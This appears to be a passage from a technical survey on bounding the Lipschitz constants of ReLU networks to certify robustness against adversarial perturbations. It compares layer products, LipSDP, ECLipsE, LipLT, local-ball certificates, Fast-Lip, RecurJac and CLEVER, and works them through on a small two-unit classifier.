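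Power iteration is the usual way to find the spectral norm of a large matrix W. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases v's component along the direction W stretches most, relative to its other components, so v turns towards that direction and ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖. For the small classifier's first matrix, each round multiplies the first coordinate of v by 18 and the second by 32 before rescaling.

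The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a certificate based on too few rounds can be false. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) points to an alternative, Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Starting with W, each round replaces the current matrix with its transpose times itself, which squares the spectral norm. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never less than its spectral norm, so the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm after k rounds is an upper bound on ‖W‖.

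| Rounds | Power iteration, starting from equal coordinates | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 5.35 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 5.54 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 5.62 | 5.66 |

The true norm is √32, or about 5.657.

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across an image. Written out as a matrix, a layer that turns 64 channels of 32 by 32 values into 64 others would have 4.3 billion entries, although with 3 by 3 filters it has only 36,864 different weights. Power iteration can avoid building the matrix by applying the convolution itself, followed by the transposed convolution that training software already uses to compute gradients.

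A layer's Lipschitz constant can be larger than the norm of its list of weights. For example, a filter that adds each value in a long row to its right-hand neighbour has weights (1, 1), whose norm is √2. But the filter doubles a row of equal values, so its constant is 2.

Szegedy and colleagues used this dependence on frequency to compute the norm. A Fourier transform splits the image into waves without changing its length as a vector, and a convolution acts on each frequency separately, through a small matrix that connects input channels to output channels. The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. If the filter moves several pixels at a time, it mixes some frequencies, and the matrices have more columns. AlexNet's first layer has 3 input channels, 96 output channels and a step of 4 pixels, which gives a 96 by 48 matrix for each frequency.

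### Why the product is too large

The small classifier's product, 8, is too large because its two layers respond most strongly to different directions. The first matrix stretches (0, 1) the most and turns it into (4, 4). The second matrix subtracts one entry from the other, so it turns (4, 4) into 0 and stretches vectors along (1, −1) the most, by √2. The first matrix produces those vectors from inputs along (1, 0), which it stretches by only √18. The steepest slope is therefore √18 × √2 = 6.

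More layers give more chances for such mismatches. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the next divides it by 10, the two together change nothing, but the product of their norms is 10. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for networks of square matrices without activation functions. If the matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their norms equals the true constant of 1 only when each matrix stretches every direction equally.

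Units that never turn on can make the bound arbitrarily bad. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

The layer product is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶. But y is never negative, so the second unit's input is never positive. This means z is zero for every x, so the true constant is 0. In a deep network it can be hard to tell whether a unit is dead in this way, because that depends on which values the earlier layers can produce.

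Biases matter for a related reason, since they determine whether units reach their steepest slopes at the same input. Kuang and colleagues add up d copies of ReLU(x + b) with alternating signs. If all the biases are equal, the copies cancel and the constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the terms of one sign can be on while the others are off, and the constant is d/2. The layer product is d in both cases because it doesn't depend on the biases.

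The product also depends on how the network happens to be written. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can scale up a unit's incoming weights and bias and scale down its outgoing weights to match. For example, the small classifier is the same function as

ReLU(30x1 + 40x2)/10 − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3

but this version has a layer product of about 50.3 instead of 8. Kuang and colleagues use such rescaling to show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with as large a product as one likes. Conversely, a good choice of scales can reduce the product without changing the function.

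These causes compound with depth. Kuang and colleagues cite published cases in which the layer product was too large by a factor of about 100, and a 100-layer network with random weights for which the factor exceeded 10²⁰. The gap is much smaller for networks trained to keep the product small, which is why it was only 1.42 for the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for large radii.

### LipSDP

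The layer product uses the fact that ReLU never increases a distance. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, also use the fact that ReLU never decreases as its input grows. If a unit's input changes by v, its output changes by some u between 0 and v. Both facts fit into a single inequality,

u(v − u) ≥ 0

Kuang and colleagues show how much the second fact lowers the bound, using a one-input network that subtracts one unit from another, with weights such as 3 and 2. If we know only that each unit's slope lies between −1 and 1, the difference could be as steep as 3 + 2 = 5. If we know that the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the steepness is at most 3.

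LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, combines these inequalities into a proof that the output cannot change too fast. For the small classifier, the proof is short enough to write out. Let two inputs differ by (a, b). The units' inputs then differ by v₁ = 3a + 4b and v₂ = −3a + 4b. If their outputs differ by u₁ and u₂, the score changes by u₁ − u₂. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, together with non-negative multipliers t₁ and t₂, such that

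(u₁ − u₂)² + 2t₁u₁(v₁ − u₁) + 2t₂u₂(v₂ − u₂) ≤ ρ(a² + b²)

for all real numbers a, b, u₁ and u₂. With t₁ = t₂ = 2, the left side equals

36a² + 32b² − (u₁ − u₂ − 6a)² − 2(u₁ + u₂ − 4b)²

This is at most 36(a² + b²), so ρ = 36 works. For actual network inputs, the two terms with multipliers are never negative, so dropping them leaves (u₁ − u₂)² ≤ 36(a² + b²). The score therefore changes by at most √36 = 6 times the distance, which is the exact constant in this case.

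For a larger network, the condition is that a symmetric matrix built from the weights, ρ and the multipliers has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum. Any multipliers that satisfy the condition give a valid upper bound, even if they are not the best ones. But a solver that stops before the condition holds can return a number that is too low, as happened with the bicycle-hire network in Splittgerber's tests.

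LipSDP can still be far from the exact constant because the biases cancel when one input is subtracted from another, so its bound has to hold for every network with the same weights, whatever the biases. The network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has a constant of 1, but LipSDP must return at least 2 for it because ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1) has the same weights and a constant of 2. For Kuang and colleagues' dead unit, it must return at least 10⁶, since adding a positive bias to the second unit would create a slope that steep.

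Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer and is the fastest, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per unit. LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of units, but it is not valid. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed this with a network of two hidden units that approximates a cosine and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. For this network, any positive number satisfies the conditions LipSDP-Network sets for a bound.

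The error comes from comparing the changes in two different units. Suppose one unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 1. The first unit's input rises by 0.5 more, but its output doesn't change, while the second unit's output rises by 1. The paired inequality relies on the assumption that the unit whose input rises more also has the larger rise in output. The other two versions don't use this assumption.

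Some of the evidence for LipSDP's accuracy is also weaker than it looks. In tests on handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found bounds close to ‖W_K … W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and concluded that these bounds were close to the true constants. They describe this norm as a lower bound on the constant, which is true if some region has every unit on. The small classifier's top wedge is such a region, and the norm there is 6. But for the dead unit, the norm is 10⁶ while the true constant is 0. LipSDP-Neuron did give smaller upper bounds than the other methods they tried, and Splittgerber's exact calculations later confirmed that it can be very accurate on small networks.

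LipSDP's running time grows quickly with the number of units. On a computer with nine processor cores, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 units, but for this Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into groups of five layers and multiplied the groups' bounds. Doing so brings back, at each split, the mismatch between layers that LipSDP was meant to remove.

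### Faster methods

Two approaches solve LipSDP more efficiently without losing accuracy. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most of the large matrix can be zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to split the problem into smaller parts. It allows multipliers for pairs of nearby units, so the counterexample by Pauli and colleagues also applies to it unless those multipliers are omitted. EP-LipSDP, which Wang and colleagues review, restates LipSDP as an eigenvalue optimisation problem, which simpler methods can solve to the same optimum with much less memory.

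ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, solves one small semidefinite program per layer. The layer product passes a single number from one layer to the next, the greatest distance the output can have moved. ECLipsE instead passes on a quadratic inequality that limits movement differently in different directions. After the first layer of the small classifier, it can pass on

(u₁ − u₂)²/36 + (u₁ + u₂)²/162 ≤ a² + b²

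The output layer uses only the difference u₁ − u₂, which the inequality limits to 6 times the distance. The layer product relies only on the length of (u₁, u₂), which is at most √32 times the distance, so it allows a score change of 8 times the distance.

ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers using the weights of that layer and the next, but not those of any later layer, so in a deep network it can miss the best combination. Wang and colleagues report that its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, but its memory use does not grow with depth.

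The variant ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with a formula that mainly requires a spectral norm for each layer. It is much faster but usually gives a looser bound. Wang and colleagues describe several refinements, including ECLipsE-SN, ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-Shift, which use other formulas and often give smaller bounds with a similar amount of computation.

LipLT, the method in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, avoids semidefinite programs altogether. It writes ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2, which splits a network with one hidden layer into a linear part and a part that uses absolute values. Adding the two constants gives

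½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖

For the small classifier this is ½ · 6 + ½ · 8 = 7. The first term accounts for how the two layers align and is at most half the layer product, so the total is at most the layer product.

The same step helps with blocks that add their input back. The function x − ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding the constants of x and ReLU(x) gives a bound of 2. Writing the function as x/2 − |x|/2 gives a bound of ½ + ½ = 1.

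| Method | Bound for the small classifier | Certified ℓ2 radius at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 8 | 0.375 |
| LipLT | 7 | 0.43 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 6.67 | 0.45 |
| ECLipsE | 6 | 0.50 |
| LipSDP | 6 | 0.50 |

Newer work tries to recover the information that these methods lose by ignoring biases. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer calculation to a chosen region of inputs, where some units may be known to stay on or off. In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published a method for global bounds, which Kuang and colleagues describe as wrapping an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program. The method can reduce some of the looseness caused by biases and dead units, but the computation it needs limits the size of the network.

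### How much rescaling alone can recover

Rescaling the units does not change LipSDP-Neuron's bound, because its multipliers can adjust to the new scales. LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier per layer, so it cannot adjust. Since one can also rescale the units directly and then take the ordinary layer product, Kuang and colleagues asked how much of the advantage of semidefinite methods comes from this adjustment.

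One experiment used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits to 97% test accuracy. A standard optimiser then adjusted 200 positive scales, one for each hidden unit, to minimise the product of spectral norms.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Layer product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

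Rescaling closed 54% of the gap between the layer product and ECLipsE in about a ninth of the time ECLipsE took. For the same margin, the certified radius is 22% larger with rescaling than with the plain layer product, and 50% larger with ECLipsE. Any positive scales give a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early cannot produce a false certificate.

This test used a single small network, and the times depend on the software. Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE with a general-purpose solver at a very strict tolerance, so a faster implementation might narrow the difference in time. They report that with other training set-ups, such as an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, rescaling makes the layer product nearly equal to the bounds from ECLipsE and LipSDP.

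### Choosing a method

Exact search is a sensible first choice for a network with a few dozen hidden units. LipSDP-Neuron suits networks that have finished training and have up to a few thousand units. For networks too deep for LipSDP-Neuron, ECLipsE avoids LipSDP's single large semidefinite program, but EP-LipSDP is the better choice when accuracy matters more than time.

The layer product and LipLT are usually the best choices for large image classifiers because they need little more than multiplications by the weight matrices, which graphics processors do quickly. Both are also practical to use during training, which can reduce a bound that is too large. For a trained ReLU network, rescaling the units first may give a smaller bound than the plain product.

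All these semidefinite methods use the ℓ2 norm. Their bounds also hold for ℓ∞ perturbations after multiplication by the square root of the number of inputs. For the small classifier, this raises LipSDP's bound from 6 to about 8.5, which is still better than the 14 from multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ norms. With thousands of inputs, the conversion factor is much larger, and the product of the ℓ∞ norms may be the smaller bound. Both are valid upper bounds, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

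With several classes, the pairwise bound L_h · ‖w_c − w_j‖ treats the last layer separately from the earlier ones, whose constant is L_h. In the small classifier, L_h is exactly √32 for the first layer and its ReLUs, but the bound is still √32 × √2 = 8. The semidefinite program gives 6 only if it includes the final subtraction. For ten classes, this takes up to 45 programs, one per pair, which is reasonable for a finished network but too slow to repeat throughout training.

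## Using a constant that holds only near the input

The global Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest piece, even if that piece is too far from an input to affect its classification. For the classifier f(x) = ReLU(3x1 + 4x2) − ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2) − 3, the constant of 6 comes from the top wedge. The input (2, 0) lies in the right wedge, 1.2 from both lines where pieces meet. Any perturbation shorter than 1.2 therefore keeps the input in the right wedge, where the slope is 5. Using 5 instead of 6 raises the certified radius from 3/6 = 0.5 to 3/5 = 0.6, which is the true distance to the decision boundary.

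### The guarantee for a ball around the input

The general form of this certificate comes from Hein and Andriushchenko. Let L(R) be the Lipschitz constant of the score over the ball of radius R around x, which contains every input within a distance R. Then no perturbation shorter than

min(R, |f(x)|/L(R))

can change the class. If δ is shorter than R, the whole segment from x to x + δ lies in the ball, so the score changes by at most L(R)‖δ‖. This is less than |f(x)| if δ is also shorter than |f(x)|/L(R). The radius cannot exceed R because L(R) does not limit the slope outside the ball. With several classes, one applies the formula to the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's, and takes the smallest result.

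Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is especially misleading for the most desirable classifiers. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions determine its global constant. For example, suppose a score with one input equals 100x between −0.01 and 0.01, 1 above that range and −1 below it. At x = 0.5, the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5, but the global constant of 100 certifies a radius of only 0.01. The score is flat within 0.49 of this input, so the constant on a ball of that radius is 0, which certifies a radius of 0.49.

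The ball must be at least as large as the radius being certified, but a larger ball may contain steeper pieces, which reduce the certified radius. At (2, 0), a ball of radius 0.3 certifies only 0.3, any ball of radius 0.6 to 1.2 certifies 0.6, and a ball of radius 2 certifies 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the largest certified radius over all values of R.

Because L(R) never decreases as R grows, a binary search can find the best ball. If R · L(R) is less than the margin, the whole ball is safe and the search moves to a larger one. Otherwise, it moves to a smaller one. Every ball gives a valid certificate, so the search can stop at any point.

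Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, improve the formula by using many balls at once. At a distance t from x, the slope is at most L(t), so a perturbation of length r changes the score by at most

∫₀ʳ L(t) dt

The certified radius is the r at which this integral reaches the margin. For example, the margin at (−1, 0) is 6. The slope is at most 5 out to a distance of 0.6, where the top wedge begins, and at most 6 beyond that. The integral is therefore 5 × 0.6 = 3 at a distance of 0.6 and grows by the remaining 3 over the next 0.5, so the certified radius is 1.1.

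| Input | Distance to the nearest other wedge | Global constant | Best single ball | Integral | True distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.55 |

The three middle columns are certified ℓ2 radii. A single ball helps at (2, 0) and (1.5, 0), where the decision boundary is closer than the steepest piece. All four wedges meet at the origin, so even the smallest ball there has a constant of 6. On these five inputs, using local constants instead of the global one raises certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.55 from 20% to 40%.

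### Certificates from a single piece

The simplest local certificate uses a ball that fits inside one piece, where the constant is just the length of the gradient. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, work out when this certificate is exact. They compare two distances:

- d_B is the distance from x to the border of its region.
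- d_D is the distance from x to the decision boundary that the region's formula would have if it applied everywhere.

If d_D is at most d_B, then d_D is the true distance to the decision boundary, because the classifier is linear throughout the ball. Otherwise the certified radius is d_B, since the formula may change beyond that distance. At (2, 0), d_D is 0.6 and d_B is 1.2, so the radius of 0.6 is exact. At (−1, 0), d_D is 1.2 but d_B is 0.6, so the single-piece certificate is 0.6, which is worse than the 1.0 from the global constant.

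Both distances are quick to compute in a deep network. On the region containing x, the input to each hidden unit is an affine function v · x + a, and the distance from x to the hyperplane where the unit switches is |v · x + a|/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the dual norm of v. The smallest of these distances is d_B. Finding all the vectors v takes only slightly more work than computing the network's output.

d_B tends to be small because it is the minimum over all the hidden units, and in a network with thousands of them at least one is usually close to switching. Croce and colleagues found that after ordinary training the regions were too small to give useful guarantees. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on handwritten digits, d_D was at most d_B for only 0.02% of test images.

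They enlarged the regions by adding a penalty to the training objective:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

The first term is positive when the region's border is closer than γ_B, and the second is positive when the decision boundary is closer than γ_D. For a misclassified example, d_D counts as negative, so the penalty also pushes the example towards the correct side. In practice, they averaged each term over several of the nearest hyperplanes and gradually used fewer as training progressed.

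| Data and network | Exact distance found, ordinary training | Exact distance found, with penalty | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
| Clothing, 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| Clothing, 10 hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% | 10.53% | 11.73% |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
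| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.73% | 7.40% |

The results depend heavily on the data and the type of network. The penalty made nearly every traffic-sign image exactly solvable in the fully connected networks but none in the convolutional network, which was also the most accurate.

Moving the decision boundary away does not by itself give a large certified radius. On the traffic-sign network with ten hidden layers, the full penalty gave an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64, computed with a different certification method. With only the second term, the average was 0.12. Attacks found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.67 with the full penalty and 0.48 with only the second term. Much of the difference in certified radius was therefore in how much robustness the method could prove.

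Larger regions also help exact solvers, because fewer units can switch near each image. For a convolutional digit classifier with ordinary training, a mixed-integer solver limited to two minutes per image took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and settled only 1% of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

Exact distances can also be used to check attacks. For one traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues knew the exact distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest then available, on those images. For 2,330 of them, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than the exact distance, and in the worst case it was 235% longer. The attack also took almost ten times as long as computing the exact distances.

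### Which units can switch inside a ball

When a ball of radius R crosses several regions, one can still bound the Lipschitz constant within it by working out which units can switch there. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b receives w · x + b at the centre x, and this value can rise or fall by at most R‖w‖ within the ball. If the resulting interval is entirely positive, the unit is always on in the ball, and if it is entirely negative, the unit is always off. Otherwise its state is undecided.

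At (2, 0) with R = 1, the first unit's input lies between 6 − 5 = 1 and 6 + 5 = 11, and the second unit's input lies between −11 and −1. Neither interval contains 0, so both units' states are certain and the gradient is (3, 4) throughout the ball. With R = 1.5, the intervals are −1.5 to 13.5 and −13.5 to 1.5. Both now contain 0, so neither unit's state is certain.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use these states in a method called Fast-Lip. Like LipBaB, it bounds the absolute value of each gradient entry separately and takes the norm of the vector of these bounds. At R = 1.5 this gives about 7.21, which is the bound LipBaB starts from on the whole plane and is larger than the global constant of 6. For a ball of radius 1.2 or less, the bound does not exceed the global constant.

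Hein and Andriushchenko had already used similar intervals for networks with one hidden layer, but they bounded the squared length of the gradient instead of its entries. The squared length is a sum over pairs of units. For the small classifier it is 25 if only one unit is on and 25 + 25 − 14 = 36 if both are. When both are undecided, their method keeps the positive terms and drops the negative one, which bounds the length by √50, or about 7.07. They note that the computation grows rapidly for deeper networks because it must treat almost every path through the network separately.

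Fast-Lip handles deeper networks one layer at a time. It first needs an interval for the input to each unit in the later layers. The companion method Fast-Lin computes these intervals by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. For example, if z lies between −1.5 and 13.5, then ReLU(z) lies between 0.9z and 0.9z + 1.35. Replacing the ReLUs with these lines gives affine upper and lower bounds on the input to any later unit, and the dual norm gives the extremes of both bounds over the ball. Fast-Lip then multiplies the ranges of the gradient entries through the layers, without calling an optimisation solver.

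Weng and colleagues compared average certified ℓ2 radii on 100 images per network. Each radius applies only to changes into one randomly chosen class, so a smaller perturbation could still move the image into another class.

| Network | Layer product | Fast-Lip | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 1.88 |
| Digits, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 2.04 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 0.177 | 0.065 | 1.89 |
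| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.97 |

Fast-Lip's bound loosens quickly with depth. The attack distance is about 3 times its radius for the two-layer network and about 240 times for the seven-layer one. On two of the networks, Fast-Lip gave a worse bound than the layer product, even though the exact local constant is never larger than the global one. Fast-Lin, which bounds the gap between two scores without using a Lipschitz constant, certified a larger average ℓ2 radius than Fast-Lip on all six networks.

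RecurJac recovers some of what Fast-Lip loses by tracking how the ranges depend on each other. Suppose two undecided units, when on, each raise their output at a rate of 1 as the input grows. The score rises at a rate of 1 + t with the first unit's output and 2 − t with the second's, where t is 1 if some later unit is on and 0 if it is off. Each rate is at most 2, so adding the separate limits gives 4. But both rates are always positive, so the slope is steepest when both units are on, and it is then (1 + t) + (2 − t) = 3 for either value of t. RecurJac uses known signs this way to settle the states of undecided units. It then merges their weights with those of the next layer, which leaves a shallower network, and repeats.

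For a network with H layers, RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, computing one local constant took 10.5 seconds with RecurJac and 2.4 seconds with Fast-Lip. In small balls, RecurJac's constants were sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. As the ball grew, they levelled off at a value that holds globally, still far below the layer product. The certified radius improved less. On a four-layer digit network trained on adversarial examples, the average ℓ∞ radius against the runner-up class rose from 0.042 with Fast-Lip to 0.074 with RecurJac.

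### How the exact constant grows with the region

Branch and bound usually takes less time on a smaller region, because fewer pieces overlap it. Splittgerber tested this with ExLipBaB on the larger MaxMin network for the wine data.

| Range of each input | Exact ℓ2 constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
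| unlimited | 4.23 | about 6 min |

The network predicts a number instead of a class, but its constants show how much a local constant could increase the certified radius of a classifier with the same slopes. At the centre of these boxes, a score with a margin of 0.3 would have a certified radius of 0.071 using the global constant and 0.090 using the constant for the smallest box. With a margin of 1, the smallest box certifies a radius of only 0.1, because a longer perturbation could leave the box. The box from −0.4 to 0.4 gives 1/4.12, or about 0.243, only slightly more than the 0.236 from the global constant.

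Each of these boxes surrounds a single point, so an input elsewhere needs its own calculation. Local constants are therefore most useful when there are few inputs to certify, or when the global constant is much too large.

### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

For large image networks, sampling gradients near an input is much easier than proving a bound. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) based a robustness score called CLEVER on such samples. For each image and rival class, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image. At each point, they computed the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's score and the rival's, and they kept the largest gradient norm in each batch.

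The steepest sampled gradient is usually less steep than the true maximum, so CLEVER estimates that maximum from the 500 batch maxima. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only a member of one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and uses its upper limit as the local constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or the ball's radius if that is smaller.

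Statistical tests rarely rejected the fit, but this does not show that the estimated limit is correct. A ReLU network has only finitely many gradients, so a continuous distribution can describe their norms only approximately. The sample can also miss a small, steep region. If the region fills one millionth of the ball, the probability that all 512,000 points miss it is about 60%.

In high dimensions, most of the samples also lie too far from the input, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the chance that any of 512,000 uniformly drawn points lies within 4.9 of the image is only about 7%. Yet the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the predictions of Weng and colleagues' digit networks with average ℓ2 perturbations of about 1.1 to 1.5.

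CLEVER can still be a good estimate on average. On a small two-layer digit network, an exact solver put the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example at 0.078. CLEVER's average score was 0.043, and Fast-Lip's average proven lower bound was 0.027. But individual scores can be too high. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER's ℓ2 scores with successful attacks on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On one of them, Inception-v3, the score exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example for up to 25% of images. They report that the excess was fairly small, but the score was not a safe radius for those images.

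Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. This hardly changes the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. If the small classifier's inputs are rounded this way, the score at (2, 0) is still 3 and a perturbation of about 0.6 still changes the class, but CLEVER would sample only zero gradients and return its maximum value of 5.

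A staircase function is not continuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant and falls outside CLEVER's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function continuous and piecewise-linear. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small, even as the true constant grows. He adds that numerical rounding can make gradients vanish by accident. When this happens, a user can't tell from CLEVER's output whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

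Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore keep the staircase when computing the network's scores but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. Neither kind made the network look more robust, as the average ℓ2 CLEVER score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

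Using substitute gradients answers the staircase example only if the designer knows which part of the network hides the true gradients. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who recognised the staircase could remove it, but he was concerned about failures nobody notices. The substitute gradients also belong to a different function from the one that makes the predictions, so their largest norm does not bound the slope of the predicting function. CLEVER can help compare networks or suggest that a stronger attack may exist, but a certificate requires a proved upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

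## Building and training classifiers with a small known constant

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant more accurately can enlarge the certified radius only up to the true distance to the decision boundary. Certifying a larger radius requires a different network. Training that accounts for the Lipschitz constant can move the boundary away from the examples. It can also make the easily computed layer-product bound much more accurate, as it did for the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for large radii.

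Dividing all the scores by the same number shrinks the constant and the margins by the same factor, so a small constant alone does not improve the robustness bound. Most designs therefore fix the constant, usually at 1, and train the network to produce large margins within that limit.

### How small the constant can be

The distance between the classes limits what any classifier can achieve. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that if training examples of opposite classes are always more than c apart, some score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/c correctly classifies every training example and every input less than c/2 from a training example.

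If examples of opposite classes are always more than c apart, a classifier can use the following score. At x, the score is 1 − (2/c)‖x − x⁺‖ if the nearest positive example x⁺ is within c/2, −1 + (2/c)‖x − x⁻‖ if the nearest negative example x⁻ is within c/2, and 0 otherwise. Its graph has a cone pointing up at each positive example and a cone pointing down at each negative one. Cones of opposite classes never overlap because their centres are more than c apart. The margin at each example is 1, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant 2/c gives a radius of c/2.

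Among the five test inputs used earlier for the small classifier, the closest pair with different true classes is (0, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 1 apart. With c just below 1, the cones classify all five correctly with radii just under 0.5. The small classifier misclassifies (−1, 0) and has a certified radius of only 0.25 at (1.5, 0).

For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in ℓ2, so a suitable score could certify those images out to a radius of 2.29. Researchers usually report results on this dataset at a much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

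However, the cones memorise the examples, and Huster and colleagues expect them to do poorly on new inputs. Computing the score also requires storing nd numbers for n examples of d input values each, or about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2023) suggests that this size is hard to avoid. Kuang and colleagues cite it as proof that Lipschitz learning needs overparameterized networks, meaning networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data. The theorem assumes noisy labels, a well-behaved distribution of inputs, and inputs scaled so that typical examples are about one unit apart. For n examples with d input values each, a network with p parameters whose training error is below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant at least of the order of √(nd/p). About n parameters can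 be enough to memorise n labels, but the constant is then of the order of √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Bringing it down to the order of 1 takes about nd parameters, as many numbers as the cones store. These orders of magnitude do not predict the size a particular network needs.

In 2018, Huster and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 500 hidden units and a penalty on its layer product. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified radii up to a point, after which accuracy fell and the certificates stopped improving. The certificates were about as weak on the training data as on new data, so the classifier was underfitting because it could not represent the function it needed.

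### What plain ReLU layers cannot represent

The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 2. Huster and colleagues prove that, for ℓ∞ perturbations, no ordinary ReLU network can represent |x| with a smaller product.

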